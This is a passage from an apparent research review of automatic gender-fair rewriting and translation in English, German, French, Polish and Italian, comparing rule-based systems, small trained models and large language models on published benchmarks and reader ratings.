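The models rarely changed a stated *he* or *she*. They added a gender most often where the text used a title such as *Mrs.* or a family word such as *husband*. A human editor would have made some of those additions too, but the study had no human editors for comparison. Adding a gender to an occupation is harder to justify. A *social worker* became "the nice lady", and where an occupation suggested neither gender, the models used *he* more often than *she*.

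The models also misread singular *they*. They turned a roofer who "came pretty quickly" into "these guys" and a neighbour called Mr. Jackson into "the Jacksons". Sometimes they changed *he* to *they*, but only when the pronoun went against a stereotype, as with a male florist or hairdresser, or when the occupation suggested neither gender. The scoring counted these changes to *they* as acceptable, although Kotek and colleagues note that using a neutral pronoun for someone who has asked for a gendered one can itself be misgendering.

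Instructions help language models avoid assuming a person's gender. Sitaram, de Wynter and colleagues (2025), in *A Multilingual, Culture-First Approach to Addressing Misgendering in LLM Applications*, had GPT-4o summarise invented meeting transcripts in 27 languages, including English. Native speakers found an unfounded assumption about someone's gender in 70 per cent of the summaries. This fell to 24 per cent when GPT-4o had instructions for each language that native speakers had helped to write. Mistakes about a stated gender fell from 26 to 14 per cent, and the summaries read slightly better. These figures are averages over languages that mostly mark gender more than English does, so the English figures are probably lower.

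GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash are well over a year older than the newest models, which may do better. Somewhat newer models still change more than a user asks for. Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, gave 86 student essays to GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku. Even when asked for minimal edits, the models cut the number of pronouns of all kinds, including *I*, by 31 to 56 per cent. When people revised the same essays, the count of any type of word typically changed by less than 5 per cent.

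### Accuracy, cost and predictability

| | Rules | Small trained model | Large language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with one person | 94 to 96 per cent of sentences right | Word error rate of 0 to 1 per cent | 95 to 99 per cent of sentences right |
| Can change one person only | With a coreference program | Not in the 2021 versions | Yes, with some mistakes |
| Cost | A parser and a grammar checker or language model for every sentence | A few hours of training, then cheap to run | No training, but far more computation for every sentence |
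| Typical failure | Wrong verb or wrong form of *they* | Odd spaces and symbols | Changes to unrelated words |

Training the small NeuTral model took 6.2 hours and emitted about 1.7 kilograms of carbon dioxide, and the trained model needs no parser. For a fixed job such as offering a *they* version of short translations, there is little reason to use a larger model.

Rules are the most predictable approach because a developer can trace each error to its cause. They can still change other words if they include a general grammar checker. On the Reddit sentences, the checker in the NeuTral rules made 11 corrections unrelated to gender, such as *cause* to *because*. Of the three approaches, only large models can follow a text about several people without extra tools, but unrequested changes are also hardest to spot in such texts. A developer could combine rules with a large model by asking the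 model only to mark which words refer to the person in question, then using a table and a parser to replace them. This is the design of Lund and colleagues with a much better way to identify who each word refers to, and it would prevent the model from inventing a sentence or dropping an *I*.

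## Rewriting text in languages that mark gender on nouns

Rewriting English text mostly means replacing pronouns and correcting a few verbs. German, French, Italian and Polish also mark gender on articles, adjectives and most nouns for people, so changing one noun can require changes in the rest of the sentence. The English rewriters of 2021 got fewer than 1% of words wrong on most tests, while the best German rewriter in a 2023 comparison got about 13% wrong.

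### One noun and the words that must follow it

A writer has to change five of the nine words in the German sentence "Ein neuer Berater, der gestern anfing, sucht seinen Schlüssel" ("A new adviser who started yesterday is looking for his key") to use the gender star. In the plural, "Neue Berater, die gestern anfingen, suchen ihre Schlüssel", only the noun changes.

| Word | Singular, masculine | Singular, gender star | Plural, masculine | Plural, gender star |
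|---|---|---|---|---|
| Article | ein | ein\*e | (none) | (none) |
| Adjective | neuer | neue\*r | neue | neue |
| Noun | Berater | Berater\*in | Berater | Berater\*innen |
| Relative pronoun | der | der\*die | die | die |
| Possessive | seinen | seinen\*ihren | ihre | ihre |

The plural is easier because German articles, adjectives and pronouns have the same plural forms for every gender. In the singular, they vary with both gender and case. For example, *mit einem neuen Berater* ("with a new adviser") becomes *mit einem\*r neuen Berater\*in*, where the article and noun change but the adjective doesn't. Neutral rewording doesn't save much work. If the writer chooses *eine neue beratende Person*, the relative pronoun and the possessive must become feminine to match *Person*.

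A program also has to know which words refer to the adviser, because *seinen* should stay if the key belongs to a man in the previous sentence. Some nouns refer to a person only sometimes, such as *Leiter*, which can mean "leader" or "ladder".

### Learning from a biased translator

Diesner-Mayer and Seidel (2022) used hand-written rules to rewrite German text in *Supporting Gender-Neutral Writing in German*. Their system needs a parser, a database of inflected words, and programs that analyse word forms, resolve pronouns and recognise names. Amrhein, Schottmann and colleagues (2023) found a way to do without most of this in *Exploiting Biased Models to De-bias Text*.

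The English rewriters learned from sentence pairs in which a program had written the neutral version, so the program's mistakes ended up in the text the models learned to write. Amrhein and colleagues instead started from gender-fair sentences that people had written and generated the gendered versions automatically, so the mistakes fell in the input, where they do less harm. In an English trial that still used rules, this approach matched the earlier rewriters.

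For German they replaced the rules with a translation system that was biased towards the masculine:

1. They searched a large collection of web text for German sentences containing forms such as *Schüler\*innen* or *Schüler:innen* ("pupils").
2. They had the system translate each sentence into English and back. English *student* has no gender, and in about 90 per cent of cases the German that came back was masculine.
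3. They put the masculine word into the original sentence and threw away the translator's other changes.
4. They trained a model to turn the gendered sentence back into the original.

The third step matters because translating a sentence into another language and back changes more than gender. For example, "Denn jede Begegnung mit einem\*r Schüler\*in ist anders" ("For every encounter with a pupil is different") came back with a different conjunction and word order. The researchers' program searched the returned sentence for the words spelled most like the gender-fair ones, here *einem* and *Schüler*, and inserted only those into the original sentence. A model trained on the raw translations would also have learned to reverse the translator's paraphrases.

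The resulting 8.8 million pairs contained few singular forms, so the researchers prompted a German language model with openings such as *Ein\*e Leiter\*in* and collected the text it wrote. Feminine inputs were also rare. The researchers took translations containing double forms such as *Schülerinnen und Schüler*, kept only the feminine or the masculine half of each, and trained the translator further on these with a label for the gender. With the feminine label, only 36 per cent of the forms it produced were masculine. They also added sentences that needed no change.

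#### Rules against the trained model

The test used 1,200 newspaper sentences with gendered words, balanced between masculine and feminine and between singular and plural. The table gives word error rates in per cent.

| System | Generic masculine | Generic feminine | Singular | Plural | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rewriting | 19.07 | 22.05 | 24.06 | 15.98 | 20.56 |
| Diesner-Mayer and Seidel's rules | 7.81 | 22.22 | 18.55 | 10.39 | 15.01 |
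| Trained on plain round trips | 16.13 | 19.76 | 23.22 | 11.04 | 17.95 |
| Trained model with all additions | 13.33 | 13.03 | 19.69 | 4.67 | 13.18 |

The trained model removes about 70 per cent of the errors in the unchanged text for plurals, but less than a fifth for singulars, where the rules do slightly better. This fits the adviser example, since the plural usually needs one change, while the singular needs several that must agree.

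The rules are much better on generic masculines but don't cover feminine forms. They also miss gendered words at the start of a compound, as in *Arbeitergesetz* ("employee legislation"), and any noun missing from the database. Compounds are hard for the trained model as well. In the texts it rewrote for human readers, it changed *Kundendaten* ("customer data") to *Kund\*innendaten* but left *Försterausbildung* ("forester training") unchanged.

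The trained model did better than the rules overall, but that result depends on the share of sentences with feminine forms in the test. On these figures, the rules would make fewer errors in any text where less than about three-eighths of the gendered sentences have feminine forms. Amrhein and colleagues had to balance their sample because masculine forms dominate the newspaper articles they drew on, so the rules would probably have done better on an unbalanced sample.

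Some of the rules' feminine errors may not be errors. The singular test sentences include real people as well as unspecified ones, and the reference rewrites both, so *die Ministerin* ("the minister", referring to a woman) would have to become *der\*die Minister\*in*. Amrhein and colleagues defend this by arguing that a program can't trust the gender in its input, which may come from a mistranslation. But a human editor would leave *die Ministerin* as it is when the writer knows the minister is a woman.

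#### What readers thought

Amrhein and colleagues also recruited 294 volunteers through groups that oppose gender discrimination. Of these, 141 were women, 82 nonbinary, 55 men and 16 of another gender. Each read six paragraphs from sources such as a privacy policy, card-game instructions and a leaflet for a contraceptive pill. Each paragraph was the original, the model's rewrite or a researcher's rewrite, and the volunteers didn't know which. They rated how strongly they agreed that the text was gender-fair, from 1 to 5.

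The originals averaged 1.79, the model's versions 2.93 and the researcher's 3.98. The model clearly improved the texts, but its average was just below the middle of the scale. It came closest to the human version on the pill leaflet (3.71 against 4.01), where it had changed the plural *Anwenderinnen* ("users") but left *Ihren Arzt* ("your doctor") masculine. It did worst on the card game (1.86 against 4.03), which has many singular nouns. There it wrote *der nächste Spieler\*innen*, which combines a singular article with a plural noun.

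Of the 294 respondents, 201 said they would not prefer an error-free text that isn't gender-fair to a gender-fair one with mistakes. This shows that people who care about gender-fair language will accept a flawed rewriter, though the researchers acknowledge that it may not hold for German speakers generally. They report only the ratings for gender-fairness, although their survey invitation also mentioned understandability. The human version sets a high standard because a specialist wrote it.

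### French: naming the group instead of its members

In French, a rewriter can also replace a masculine plural that refers to people of any gender with a collective noun. For example, *Les lecteurs assidus financent le journal* ("avid readers fund the newspaper") can become *Le lectorat assidu finance le journal* ("the avid readership funds the newspaper"). *Lectorat* is grammatically masculine whatever the readers' gender. The rewriter also has to make the article, adjective and verb singular to match.

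In *GeNRe*, Doyen and Todirascu (2025) built a dictionary of 315 collective nouns and compared three kinds of rewriter on 500 sentences that they had also rewritten by hand. The first is a rule-based system that looks up the collective noun and then corrects every word that depends on it. The second is a pair of small models, T5 and M2M100, trained on the rule-based system's output. The third is Claude 3 Opus, a large model that Anthropic released in 2024, which they tested with three different instructions. The table shows word error rates in per cent.

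| System | Wikipedia | European Parliament |
|---|---|---|
| No rewriting | 12.6 | 12.4 |
| Rules | 4.0 | 3.8 |
| T5, trained on the rules' output | 6.7 | 4.3 |
| M2M100, trained on the rules' output | 6.6 | 4.2 |
| Claude 3 Opus, told which noun to use | 4.7 | 4.2 |
| Claude 3 Opus, choosing the noun itself | 13.9 | 10.7 |
| Claude 3 Opus, correcting the rules' output | 11.3 | 9.0 |

Claude did almost as well as the rules when the prompt supplied the collective noun, so it could handle the grammatical agreement. When it had to choose the noun itself, it often picked one that didn't fit, such as *négoce* ("trade") for the merchants of Lübeck. Part of the high error rate comes from the scoring, which accepts only one wording and counts other acceptable collective nouns as wrong. Claude sometimes undid the rewriting when it had to correct the rules' output, for example by turning *la rébellion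 cachée* ("the hidden rebellion") back into *les rebelles cachés* ("the hidden rebels").

Unlike the NeuTral model in English, the small French models didn't outperform the rules used to generate their training data. Those rules put only about three-quarters of the dependent words into the right form, so the data probably contained too many mistakes for the models to do better. T5 also dropped the letter *œ*, turning *main-d'œuvre* ("labour") into *main-d'uvre*.

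Collective nouns can change the meaning even when the grammar is correct. In one sentence, the rules replaced "soldiers from Niger" with "the army of Niger", which makes the whole army responsible for what some soldiers did. Collective nouns also don't work for a single person, as in *un professeur doit savoir faire preuve d'autorité* ("a teacher must know how to show authority"). Doyen and Todirascu didn't have readers rate the results, so their study doesn't show whether French speakers find these rewrites natural.

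### Polish: learning from linguists

Polish marks gender on past-tense verbs as well, so "they walked" is *szli* for men or a mixed group and *szły* for women. For *Integrating gender inclusivity into large language models via instruction tuning*, Wróblewska and Żuk (2025) had trained linguists rewrite legal, journalistic, parliamentary and other texts by hand instead of generating training data automatically. Two people worked on each text independently and a third reviewed both versions. The dataset includes about 23,500 training examples and 5,300 test examples, each with an instruction, an original text and a rewritten text.

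The linguists could use double forms (*pacjenci i pacjentki*, "male and female patients"), abbreviations with a star (*pracowni\*ków/czek*, "employees"), feminine job titles for women or neutral expressions. To allow for this variety in scoring, the researchers expanded every abbreviation into its full masculine and feminine forms before comparing texts. They counted only the words that a rewrite added to the original. Where the linguists had produced two valid versions, the researchers compared the rewrite with the closer one.

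The table shows the results for Bielik, a Polish model with 11 billion parameters. Precision is the share of the words the model added that are also in the linguists' version, and recall is the share of the words the linguists added that the model also added.

| Version of Bielik | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction only | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| With solved examples | 1.2 | 5.1 | 1.9 |
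| With detailed guidelines in English | 1.7 | 15.3 | 3.1 |
| After training on the linguists' texts | 72.7 | 65.1 | 68.7 |

The jump from 0.5 to 68.7 is impressive but overstates what the untrained model lacked. One of the published instructions asks for a text without "harmful or exclusionary content" and never mentions gender, so a model could easily misunderstand the task. Detailed guidelines raised recall to 15 per cent but left precision at 1.7 per cent, meaning that for every word the model got right, it added about 57 that the linguists hadn't used. Like the larger models that rewrote English, it changed far more than the task required.

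Training fixed most of that and only slightly lowered Bielik's score on a general knowledge test, from 56.6 to 55.7 per cent. The trained model still missed a third of the words it should have added. Each linguist had marked 87 to 90 per cent of the words that the other had changed, but this measures agreement on where to make changes. The model also had to find the right words, so the two figures aren't comparable. Scoring one linguist's text against the other's would have given a proper human benchmark, but the researchers don't report one.

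Wróblewska and Żuk also trained Bielik to translate. On human-written texts translated from English into Polish, the harder direction, the best untrained version scored 43.0 on BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference translation, and the trained versions scored no more than 34.3. A human evaluator then rated 114 translations from 1 to 5. The translations with the highest BLEU scores averaged 4.1 for completeness and 4.2 for gender-fair language, while those with the lowest averaged 1.3 and 3.6. A translation can lose much of its content and still look gender-fair, so a tester has to measure completeness as well as gender-fairness.

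### Italian: neutral wording and the schwa

An Italian sentence can reveal the speaker's gender even if it contains no noun for a person. A man would say *Mi hanno portato all'ospedale* ("they took me to the hospital"), while a woman would normally say *portata*. Some writers avoid the choice by using the letter *ə* (schwa), as in *portatə*. *Il professore* ("the professor") likewise becomes *lə professorə*. Others prefer existing neutral expressions, such as *il corpo docente* ("the teaching staff") for *i professori*.

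The Gender-Fair Generation challenge, introduced in *GFG* (Frenda, Piergentili and colleagues, 2024), has three tasks: finding gendered expressions, rewriting them, and translating English into gender-fair Italian. The texts come from a university administration, the European Parliament and a set of sentences written to test gender handling. *Challenging the Abilities of Large Language Models in Italian* (Nissim, Croce and colleagues, 2025) tested four open models on these tasks, with the following scores out of 100.

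| Task | Llama 3.1, 70 billion | Llama 3.1, 8 billion | ANITA, 8 billion | Minerva, 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding gendered words, university texts | 53 | 50 | 45 | 17 |
| Finding gendered words, test sentences | 59 | 66 | 55 | 49 |
| Neutral rewriting, university texts | 61 | 18 | 51 | 53 |
| Neutral rewriting, European Parliament | 54 | 21 | 50 | 33 |
| Rewriting with the schwa | 73 | 53 | 54 | 45 |
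| Translation, European Parliament | 56 | 61 | 57 | 59 |
| Translation with the schwa | 58 | 42 | 35 | 28 |

Several of these scores overstate how well the models do. For neutral rewriting, a classifier checks only whether a text still marks gender, so a rewrite that has lost part of its meaning can pass. In the European Parliament translations, half of the English sentences make the person's gender clear and require gendered Italian, so a system that never wrote a neutral sentence would score 50. The four models scored 56 to 61.

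Nissim and colleagues therefore read 50 outputs of the largest Llama model for each combination of task and dataset. Of its Parliament translations, 6 per cent were fully neutral and 82 per cent fully gendered. When rewriting text to be neutral, it copied the original unchanged in about a quarter of cases and lost information in about a fifth, for example by turning *ricercatori* ("researchers") into "people who work". It relied heavily on *persona* ("person"), and 61 per cent of its rewordings already appeared in the prompt.

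The model had less trouble with the schwa, perhaps because replacing an ending is simpler than rephrasing a sentence. It removed the gendered endings in 64 per cent of the rewritten test sentences and kept them in 6 per cent. But in 29 per cent of outputs it put a schwa on words that didn't need one, such as *paziente* ("patient"), which is the same for all genders. In 28 per cent it used a wrong form, such as *delə* instead of *dellə* ("of the").

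Smaller models can learn the task from little data. Mainardi, Garcea and Barrón-Cedeño (2025), in *Fine-Tuning vs Prompting Techniques for Gender-Fair Rewriting of Machine Translations*, got good results by training models on about 2,300 gendered sentences paired with versions that use the schwa. Prompted models needed solved examples to do well. For neutral wording, Piergentili, Savoldi and colleagues (2025), in *Gender-Neutral Rewriting in Italian*, found that small models trained for the task matched or beat the best open general-purpose model. They also found that choosing training data for neutrality can make rewrites less faithful to the original meaning.

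People don't agree on the rules of the schwa either. The test sentences treat *studente* ("student") as masculine, so it needs a schwa, but Mainardi and colleagues regard the word as the same for all genders and had to change 74 places in the test before they could use it. Professional translators wrote the neutral versions of the Parliament sentences, and five experts annotated the university texts. But nobody has scored people on the challenge's tasks, so there is no human result to compare with the models'.

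### Choosing an approach

For German text that accepts the gender star, such as a newsletter, a small trained rewriter is a sensible choice if most of the people appear in the plural, though someone should check the singulars. Where generic masculines are the only problem, Diesner-Mayer and Seidel's rules are more accurate. Official letters are harder. The German spelling rules make no provision for the star, so these letters need neutral rewording, such as using participles like *Studierende* ("those studying") or replacing "among the villagers" with *im Dorf* ("in the village"). Amrhein and colleagues left such rewording out of their model. A large general-purpose model with a human editor is probably the best option for these letters, though none of these studies tested one in German.

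French news and institutional texts often describe groups, so a dictionary of collective nouns suits them, combined with a large language model to repair the agreement. An editor still has to check the meaning. Collective nouns cause less controversy than forms such as *professeur·e*, which add a feminine ending. But Doyen and Todirascu cite experiments suggesting that neutral wording does less to counter the tendency to picture men, so double forms or added endings are better for a writer who mainly wants to make women visible.

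For Polish, the strongest evidence supports training on expert rewrites, but the form should depend on the genre. In their guidelines, the linguists kept the gender star out of conversation transcripts and encouraged writers to give a double form in full at first mention and shorten it later. Their data contain no nonbinary forms, because these are not yet standardised, so the trained model won't help someone who wants them.

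The Italian study *Beyond Obscuration and Visibility* (2023) found that administrative texts often use the masculine for mixed groups. Neutral wording suits these texts, and a small model trained for it is cheaper to run than a large one. The gender-neutral ending -ə (schwa) makes more sense in writing for communities that already use it. Frenda and colleagues warn that the schwa can make reading harder for people with dyslexia or impaired vision, and that screen readers differ in which of the new endings they pronounce correctly.

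These recommendations may change with newer models. The frontier models of 2026 appear to have no public results on these German, French, Polish or Italian tests. The strongest general-purpose models in the studies, Claude 3 Opus and the largest Llama 3.1, date from 2024. Claude 3 Opus could already handle most French agreement when it had the right noun, so its successors have probably improved most at choosing the noun.

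## Machine translation into gender-fair language

Suppose a sentence about Robin, who uses *xe/xem/xyr*, is followed by "The students met xyr supervisor." A translator putting the second sentence into German has to make choices that don't arise in English. The table shows the main ones.

| English | Gender in the English text | Options in German |
|---|---|---|
| The students | Open | *die Studenten* (masculine), *die Studierenden* (neutral), *die Student\*innen* (inclusive) |
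| supervisor | Open | *Betreuer* (masculine), *Betreuerin* (feminine), *Betreuungsperson* (neutral), *Betreuer\*in* (inclusive) |
| xyr | Robin uses *xe* | *xiese* (a German neopronoun), *Robins* (the name), *seine* or *ihre* ("his" or "her") |

A neutral version is *Die Studierenden trafen Robins Betreuungsperson*. An inclusive one is *Die Student\*innen trafen xiese\*n Betreuer\*in*, where the possessive needs its own star because its ending agrees with *Betreuer\*in*. A system can't neutralise everything, because it has to keep any gender the source gives. If the English had *her* instead of *xyr*, the German should use the feminine possessive for Robin and still leave the gender of the students and the supervisor open.

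The right solution also depends on the target language. As Jourdan, Chevalier and Favre (2025) explain in *FairTranslate*, a test of translation from English into French, a French possessive agrees with the thing owned, not the owner. Robin's *xyr* becomes *son* or *sa*, depending on the grammatical gender of the word for the supervisor. The subject form *xe* would still need a French counterpart, such as *iel*.

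### What commercial systems did with neopronouns in 2023

Lauscher, Nozza and colleagues (2023), in *What about em?*, tested how Google Translate, Microsoft's Bing and DeepL translated 164 English sentences into Danish, Farsi, French, German and Italian. DeepL did not offer Farsi. The sentences used *he*, *she*, *they*, *xe*, *ey* and three newer kinds of pronoun: *vam* (from *vampire*), an emoji and the number 0. Native speakers of each target language judged the translations.

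The systems translated *he* and *she* 89 per cent of the time and *they* 90 per cent. They copied *xe* and *ey* into the translation about 58 per cent of the time and otherwise mostly replaced them with another word. They rarely dropped a pronoun, and did so most often in Farsi (14 per cent) and Italian (12 per cent), where speakers can leave out a subject pronoun.

When the systems translated *xe* or *ey*, they chose a gendered pronoun 56 per cent of the time, which would probably misgender the person. Copying the English pronoun into the translation can be reasonable, so the researchers did not automatically count it as an error. But the systems often treated the copied word as a name or noun. "Olivia found eir ring" became *Olivia fand einen Eir-Ring*, as if an Eir ring were a type of ring. One system turned *eirs* into *Eurren*, which isn't a German word.

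An unfamiliar pronoun could also make the rest of the translation ungrammatical. The share of grammatical translations fell by up to 16 percentage points compared with *he* and *she*, with the largest drop for the emoji pronoun. Even with *they*, only half of the Italian translations were grammatical. When translating from Danish into English, the systems turned the neopronoun *hen* into *he* about 72 per cent of the time and never into *they*.

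Lauscher and her co-authors also asked people, recruited mainly through LGBTQ groups, how a translator should treat their pronouns. Fewer than 50 people took part in the main survey. The most popular choice was a matching pronoun in the target language, but there was no consensus. German speakers translated "Liam received a good grade, so they were happy" in several ways. Some repeated *Liam*, some left out the pronoun (*und war deshalb froh*, "and was therefore happy"), and others used *die Person* or the neopronoun *dey*. The researchers recommend letting users choose, and otherwise avoiding gendered wording. For *xyr*, repeating the name is the safest default, since it can't misgender Robin.

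### Masculine by default

Most people in a text are mentioned without a neopronoun, so the more common problem for a system is how to translate nouns such as *the students*. Lardelli and colleagues had eight systems, including Google Translate, DeepL, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, translate 115 English nouns for people into German. When the systems translated singular nouns on their own, 93 to 96 per cent of the results were masculine. Feminine forms made up 2 to 4 per cent, usually for stereotyped jobs such as kindergarten teacher, and gender-fair forms made up at most 2 per cent. In the plural, 4 to 8 per cent of the results were neutral.

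They then tested whether context helped, using 215 passages from the European Parliament and 218 from Wikipedia. They analysed GPT-3.5 and DeepL, which had produced the most non-masculine forms. About 85 per cent of the translations were still masculine, about 15 per cent were neutral, and only about 1 per cent were feminine or inclusive. The neutral ones were mostly words that are neutral in the German plural anyway, such as *Angehörige* ("relatives"), or that have a common neutral alternative.

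Lardelli and colleagues conclude that context did not significantly increase the share of gender-fair forms. Context was unlikely to do so in their study because they kept only passages in which the gender was unclear or the group was mixed, so the surrounding sentences could not establish anyone's gender. The result shows that a parliamentary or encyclopaedic setting doesn't by itself lead a system to produce gender-fair German.

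### When a pronoun settles the gender

A different test uses sentences whose pronoun does show the person's gender, such as "The cook prepared a soup for the housekeeper because he helped clean the room." Here the Italian word for "housekeeper" should be masculine. Systems are usually scored by the share of sentences they translate with the right gender, but a system that always makes housekeepers feminine would be right half the time without using the pronoun.

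Manna, Mohebbi and colleagues (2026), in *Gender Disambiguation in Machine Translation*, test systems on pairs of sentences that differ only in whether the pronoun is *he* or *she*. A system gets credit only if it translates both sentences correctly, so one that ignores the pronoun scores zero. To measure how often a system defaults to the masculine, they replace the pronoun with *they* and count how many of the gender-marked translations are masculine.

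The researchers compared decoder-only models with older encoder-decoder systems, in which one part of the network reads the source and another writes the translation. The table shows percentages for English-to-Italian translation.

| System | Design | Right gender | Both sentences of a pair right | Masculine after *they* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPUS-MT | Encoder-decoder | 42.6 | 6.1 | not reported |
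| NLLB-200 | Encoder-decoder | 57.0 | 30.2 | not reported |
| mBART | Encoder-decoder | 60.9 | 38.5 | not reported |
| Llama 2, 7 billion | Decoder-only | 48.9 | 13.1 | 85.3 |
| TowerInstruct, 7 billion | Decoder-only | 58.6 | 36.7 | 75.2 |

TowerInstruct is a version of Llama 2 trained further for translation. That training nearly tripled the score on pairs and weakened the masculine default, but the model still did no better than the older mBART.

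The same five researchers tested newer models in *From Gender Priors to Contextual Disambiguation in MT* (November 2026). The strongest was TowerPlus, a 9-billion-parameter translation model built on Google's Gemma 2.

| Target language | Pairs right, Gemma 2 | Pairs right, TowerPlus | Masculine after *they*, Gemma 2 | Masculine after *they*, TowerPlus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italian | 10.2 | 64.3 | 85.7 | 89.1 |
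| French | 10.4 | 70.5 | 83.7 | 90.6 |
| German | 23.9 | 79.9 | 86.1 | 89.4 |
| Spanish | 20.4 | 87.0 | 87.4 | 92.8 |

Training for translation made the model far better at using *he* and *she* but did not reduce its masculine default. The improvement helps people who use *she* but not people who use *they*. The last two columns leave out translations that mark no gender, so they don't show how often a model used neutral wording.

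The researchers also switched off the attention heads that gave the most weight to the pronoun. In TowerInstruct, switching off 4 of 1,024 heads changed the Italian article from feminine to masculine in 74 per cent of the sentences with *she*, but from masculine to feminine in only 10 per cent of those with *he*. Switching off random heads had almost no effect. In TowerPlus, switching off 7 of 672 heads changed 27 per cent of the feminine articles and fewer than 1 per cent of the masculine ones.

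Manna and her co-authors conclude that the masculine is the default and that *she* has to override it. The results fit this conclusion, but these heads may also carry information about *he*. A model that lost that information would still default to the masculine and give the right answer.

The paper also includes a ChatGPT translation from July 2026 that uses the feminine *la governante* for "housekeeper" whether the pronoun is *he* or *she*. The example is harsh because the masculine *il governante* usually means a ruler, but ChatGPT could have chosen another word.

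### Neutral wording only where it belongs

A system that translates neutrally has to recognise when the source leaves gender open and then find wording that does the same. In *Mind the Inclusivity Gap*, Savoldi, Attanasio and colleagues (2025) tested these two steps separately with mGeNTE, a set of English sentences from the European Parliament with Italian, Spanish, German and Greek translations, 1,500 for each language. Half of the sentences specify a gender, as in "I trust the Commissioner will promise that he will exercise extra vigilance." The other half leave it open, as in "Pensioners are in favour of strengthening criminal law", where a neutral German translation could use *die Menschen in Rente* ("people in retirement").

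The researchers prompted five open models with 8 to 72 billion parameters. Every prompt stated the rule and gave four solved examples. They tested the prompts with a system message describing the model as a specialist in gender-neutral translation, with a list of techniques such as collective nouns and rephrasing, with both, and with neither. The model had to label each sentence as gendered or neutral before translating it.

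The models labelled sentences well, with average F1 scores between 0.83 and 0.94 depending on the model and language. They also correctly translated sentences with a stated gender. Neutral translation was much less reliable. When a model had labelled a sentence neutral, its translation often matched that label at a rate below chance. The exceptions were Qwen2.5 with 72 billion parameters, into Spanish and German, and Microsoft's Phi 4, into German. Results were worst for Greek and Italian.

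The models did best with both additions to the prompt and worst with neither, and the larger models gained most from them. Without them, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 did no better than the small models.

To find out why Qwen's label and its translation can disagree, the researchers estimated how much each part of the prompt contributed to the output. The label depended mostly on the statement of the rule and hardly at all on the sentence itself. Qwen seems to choose *gendered* if it finds a word such as *he* or *her*, and *neutral* otherwise. The translation depended more on the list of techniques and the neutral examples. The label contributed about equally to neutral and gendered translations, so writing *neutral* first did little to make the translation neutral. The analysis covers only one model, but it suggests improving the prompt by adding examples of neutral wording rather than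 by explaining more carefully when to use it.

### Producing new forms

Inclusive forms are a harder test than neutral wording because the system has to write words that were rare or absent in its training data. Jourdan and her co-authors tested this in French with 806 sentences about people in 62 occupations, each in a masculine, a feminine and an inclusive version. An inclusive version might begin *ce.tte diététicien.ne* ("this dietitian"). They tried four prompts: a plain request for a translation, one that told the model to be free of gender bias and "LGBTQA+ friendly", one that listed forms such as *iel* and *un·e*, and a combination of the last two. The table shows how many of the 806 inclusive sentences had any inclusive form in the translation.

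| Model | Plain request | Bias instruction | List of forms | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2, 2 billion | 5 | 9 | 29 | 49 |
| Mistral, 7 billion | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 1 | 4 | 10 | 42 |
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion | 0 | 19 | 12 | 86 |

The best result is just under 11 per cent. This understates what the models could do, because the prompt with the list told them to use these forms "only if explicitly requested" and otherwise to write the classic masculine or feminine. An English sentence with singular *they* is hardly an explicit request. The researchers added the restriction because the models otherwise put every sentence into neutral form, so the models could evidently write such forms when prompted but couldn't tell where they belonged. Also, 310 of the 806 English sentences contain no clue to gender. Translating these as masculine follows a biased default but ignores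 nothing in the source.

The models also mistranslate singular *they* as plural. In translations of 246 sentences that contain it, Gemma 2 mostly used a plural pronoun, usually *ils*. With the better prompts, nearly half the translations were still plural. The other models often did worse. Most of the sentences are unambiguous. The best models of 2026 label singular *they* better than most people, so they probably also translate it better than these models did, though nobody seems to have tested them on these sentences.

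In *Enhancing Gender-Inclusive Machine Translation with Neomorphemes and Large Language Models*, Piergentili, Savoldi and colleagues (2024) explicitly asked language models to use new gender-neutral endings in Italian. They used 841 English sentences that don't specify anyone's gender. In the Italian translations, linguists marked the 2,479 words that would need a new ending and replaced the gendered parts with placeholders. The placeholders are then filled from a table of forms, using either an asterisk or a schwa, which changes to another letter in the plural. With the asterisk, the translation of "The department chair said they might hire new professors" begins *L\* direttor\* del dipartimento*.

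The models got a short description of the task, or up to eight solved examples from which to work out the pattern, but they did not see that table. The test is therefore similar to asking someone for the plural of *wug*. The results table covers GPT-4, the best of four models. "Correct" is the share of marked words that GPT-4 produced with the new ending, and "misplaced" is the number of other words with a new ending per 100 marked words.

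| Prompt | Asterisk, correct | Asterisk, misplaced | Schwa, correct | Schwa, misplaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Description only | 42.6 | 45.8 | 28.2 | 72.8 |
| Eight examples, direct translation | 48.0 | 25.9 | 43.0 | 25.2 |
| Eight examples, masculine translation first | 55.9 | 44.7 | 58.8 | 46.9 |

GPT-4 could extend the pattern to many words it had not seen in the prompt, but it also put new endings where they didn't belong. Mixtral, the second-best model, made this mistake more often. It wrote *sperə* for *spero* ("I hope") and put a schwa on the word for *silence*. The models were better at forming the new words than at using the new endings only on words about people. However, the program also counted an ending as misplaced when GPT-4 correctly put a schwa on a synonym of the expected noun. TowerInstruct wrote no new endings without examples, and its additional training data contained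 almost none of these characters.

### Prompts, glossaries and rewriters

Someone who needs gender-fair translations today can put rules and examples in the prompt, supply a glossary, or run a rewriter on the finished translation.

Prompting has the most direct evidence. Examples and a list of techniques help, particularly with large models, but a vague appeal to fairness can make translations worse. In the French test, the bias instruction alone lowered Llama 3.3's BLEU score from 55.9 to 50.4 for masculine sentences and from 51.4 to 45.0 for feminine ones. Combined with the list of forms, it lowered the scores by less than one point.

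None of these studies tested a glossary in translation. The closest evidence comes from French rewriting, where Claude 3 Opus made about a third as many errors when the prompt supplied the collective noun. The dictionary that Lardelli and colleagues built could serve as a glossary for German. The model would still have to make other words agree grammatically with the glossary's term and identify when an entry doesn't apply, for example when the adviser is a woman.

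A rewriter splits the task into two simpler steps, translating the text and then making the translation gender-fair. GPT-4's results in Italian support this approach. When it wrote an ordinary masculine translation first, it produced more correct gender-fair endings, though it also put more endings in the wrong place.

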